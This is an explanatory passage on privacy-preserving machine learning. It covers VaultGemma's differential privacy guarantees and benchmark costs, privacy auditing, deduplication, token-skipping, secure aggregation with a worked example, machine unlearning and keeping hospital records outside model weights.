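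Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, shows how much the choice of what to protect as one unit matters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They split long documents across several sequences and sampled some documents up to seven times, counting each copy separately. For seven copies of one sequence, the limit grows to ε = 14. Leaving δ aside, this means the copies could change the probability of a given training outcome by a factor of up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

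Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of its differentially private model, that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. They recommend protecting each user's data as a whole where the data set shows which text belongs to whom. Web text rarely shows this, and a person's phone number may appear on pages that other people wrote.

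Google found no memorisation when it tested VaultGemma on about a million random training samples. Diwan, Wang and Alabi's *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* used harder cases, 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of about the same size and 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model twice as large. This result does not violate VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, which covers single sequences. It also does not show how quickly protection fades with repetition, because Google has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can count how often each passage appears in it.

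### The cost in accuracy

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The best classifier was 60% accurate at an ε of about 1. Accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8, and classifiers without differential privacy exceed 99%.

Large models need very large batches because training adds noise to every coordinate of the summed gradient, while clipping limits each record's contribution to length C. VaultGemma's training used σ = 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences per step. Across a billion coordinates, this noise has a total length of about 19,000 × C, while the clipped gradients could add up to 518,000 × C if they all pointed the same way. With 500 sequences, the noise would have been almost 40 times longer than the largest possible sum. Sinha and McKenna therefore recommend much smaller models and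 much larger batches than in ordinary training. VaultGemma's training ran on 2,048 of Google's chips.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

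Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. The comparison is fair on average, though VaultGemma did clearly worse than GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Its BoolQ scores are also less impressive than they look, because always answering "yes" would score about 62%. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and data.

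Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, the software found support for 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model that had the same training data but twice as many parameters. GPT-2, which came out before those Wikipedia articles were written, scored 39.1%.

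Private fine-tuning also improved the model less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Ordinary fine-tuning of an older model, GPT-J, on new articles about AI raised its score from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning with ε = 16 raised it only to 33.8%, about a fifth of that gain, and with ε = 8 the score was 31.6%, no better than before. These differences are small enough that chance may explain part of them. The noise seems to spread probability over more words, so the model often states something false where it might have given no answer, which is worse in a hospital if the false statement is about a patient's allergy.

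In another of their experiments, GPT-2 failed to learn invented facts at ε ≤ 13 even when each appeared 60 times per pass. That threshold probably doesn't apply to large training runs. The invented facts came to only 580 examples per pass, and VaultGemma learned many facts at ε = 2 with batches hundreds of times larger.

A hospital could fine-tune a public model on its own letters with differential privacy. This protects the letters but not the public model's original training data, which may also contain personal information.

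### Testing the guarantee

A proof describes an algorithm, and the program that implements it may contain mistakes. Auditors can look for them by turning the membership inequality around:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

If an attack catches 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ε must be at least ln 50, or 3.9, so a developer's claim that ε = 1 is wrong. Because the auditor can only estimate these rates, *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) uses confidence intervals for them. These intervals limit what a small test can show. With no false positives among 1,000 non-members, the true false positive rate could still be 0.3%, so even an attack that caught every member would establish only ε ≥ 5.8.

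Early audits required training a model hundreds of times. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes an audit that requires training it only once. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores all the canaries and guesses that the highest-scoring ones were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not. If training satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, each guess has at most an e/(1 + e) chance of being right, or about 73%. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the claim that ε = 1 is almost certainly false.

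An audit of this kind shows that something is wrong but not where. Cebere and colleagues instead run a program on two data sets that differ by one record, using the same random numbers, and compare the program's internal behavior. They found 13 privacy violations across 12 open-source libraries. The hospital could easily make one common kind of mistake by dividing every glucose reading by the highest one in the data. Removing the patient with the highest reading would then change everyone else's record, and clipping her gradient wouldn't prevent that.

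Audits often measure less leakage than the proof allows. The proof assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step and can choose a record's gradient, while a customer sees only the finished model's answers. An audit may also use a weak attack or too few trials. But the proven bound is not very loose. Modi and colleagues note that auditors have come within 30% of the proven ε for DP-SGD under several sets of assumptions, including some in which the attacker sees only the final model.

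Modi and colleagues also added a filter that removes suspicious records during training. It reduced the measured leakage to almost zero without changing the proven ε. As they acknowledge, either the filter improves privacy or existing audits can't detect the remaining leakage. The hospital should therefore treat a low audit result as a sign that the program has no obvious bugs, and base any promise to patients on the proven ε.

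### Removing duplicates and skipping tokens

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, takes much less computation than DP-SGD and usually doesn't harm the model. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that language models reproduced a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Deduplication therefore greatly reduces verbatim extraction. However, exact matching misses reworded copies, and a record that appears once can still affect the model enough for a membership test to detect it.

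Developers can reduce memorization by leaving some tokens out of the training loss. *Be like a goldfish, don't memorize!* (Hans et al., 2024) proposes skipping about one in every few tokens, chosen by a fixed calculation on the preceding words so that every copy of a passage has the same gaps. The model isn't trained to predict the skipped tokens, so it has to guess them when reproducing the passage. If a 50-token passage has 12 gaps and the model guesses each correctly half the time, it completes the whole passage about once in 4,000 attempts. But the model still trains on the other 38 tokens, which may include sensitive details such as a patient's diagnosis. This method does not limit what an attacker can learn from a single record.

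### Adding up updates without seeing them

In federated learning, secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1, and that A and B agree on 20, A and C on 5, and B and C on 9. If the first hospital in each pair adds the number and the second subtracts it, A sends 29, B sends −4 and C sends −13. The server adds these to get 12, which is also the sum of the original updates.

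| Hospital | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 20 + 5 | 29 |
| B | 7 − 20 + 9 | −4 |
| C | 1 − 5 − 9 | −13 |

The server adds these and gets 12, the same as 4 + 7 + 1, without learning any hospital's own number. Real systems use very large random numbers, and if one hospital loses its connection, the others can correct the sum.

The masks don't change the finished model, so secure aggregation doesn't protect against extraction or membership inference. To protect against these attacks, each hospital can clip its patients' gradients and add a share of the noise before masking its update. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) report that federated systems now run across millions of devices with meaningful differential privacy guarantees, and cite production systems at Google, Apple and Meta.

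### Removing a record after training

Machine unlearning tries to remove a record's influence without retraining the whole model. One reliable method must be set up before training. The hospital could split its 50,000 patients into ten groups, train a separate model on each and average their predictions. If a patient withdraws, the hospital retrains only her group's model, on a tenth of the data. However, each model learns from fewer patients, so the averaged predictions may be less accurate than those of one model trained on everyone.

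Other methods adjust the finished weights, for example by raising the loss on the patient's record. They are faster, but it is hard to tell whether they worked, because a model may stop giving the deleted information in its answers while traces remain in its internal calculations. The most direct check is to compare the model with one retrained without the record, but the hospital wanted to avoid the expense of retraining.

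*A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025) still calls reliable evaluation of unlearning an open question. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, 2026) offers a statistical test that can disprove a claim of successful unlearning. Google presents another test in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026), but its developers have not yet validated it on large language models, according to *Machine unlearning* (Nachez). Failing a test proves that information remains in the model, but a model may pass only because the test was too weak.

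Unlearning also doesn't change copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded. Anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one, and the records on which the two differ most are probably the ones the hospital deleted.

### Keeping records outside the weights

If a system only needs to look up records, its developer can leave them out of training. For example, a hospital might want a chatbot that tells doctors about their patients' allergies. It can keep the records in a database, and the software can add the relevant one to the prompt when a doctor asks. Deleting a patient's record from the database then keeps it out of future answers, unless the chatbot can still get it from a backup, log or saved conversation.

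The software must check the doctor's permissions before it fetches the record, because users can often extract whatever is in a model's prompt.

A search system can also leak data through its similarity scores, which measure how closely each stored record matches a query. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to these scores to make them differentially private. In one test, accuracy with the database fell from 55.5% without noise to 39.4% at ε = 1, below the baseline of about 46%. At ε = 100 it recovered to between 52% and 55%, but an ε that large guarantees practically no privacy. Strict access checks are likely to be more useful than noise.

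The hospital's risk classifier can't keep its records outside the weights in this way, because it has to learn how twenty measurements relate to disease across thousands of patients, and its weights contain those relationships.
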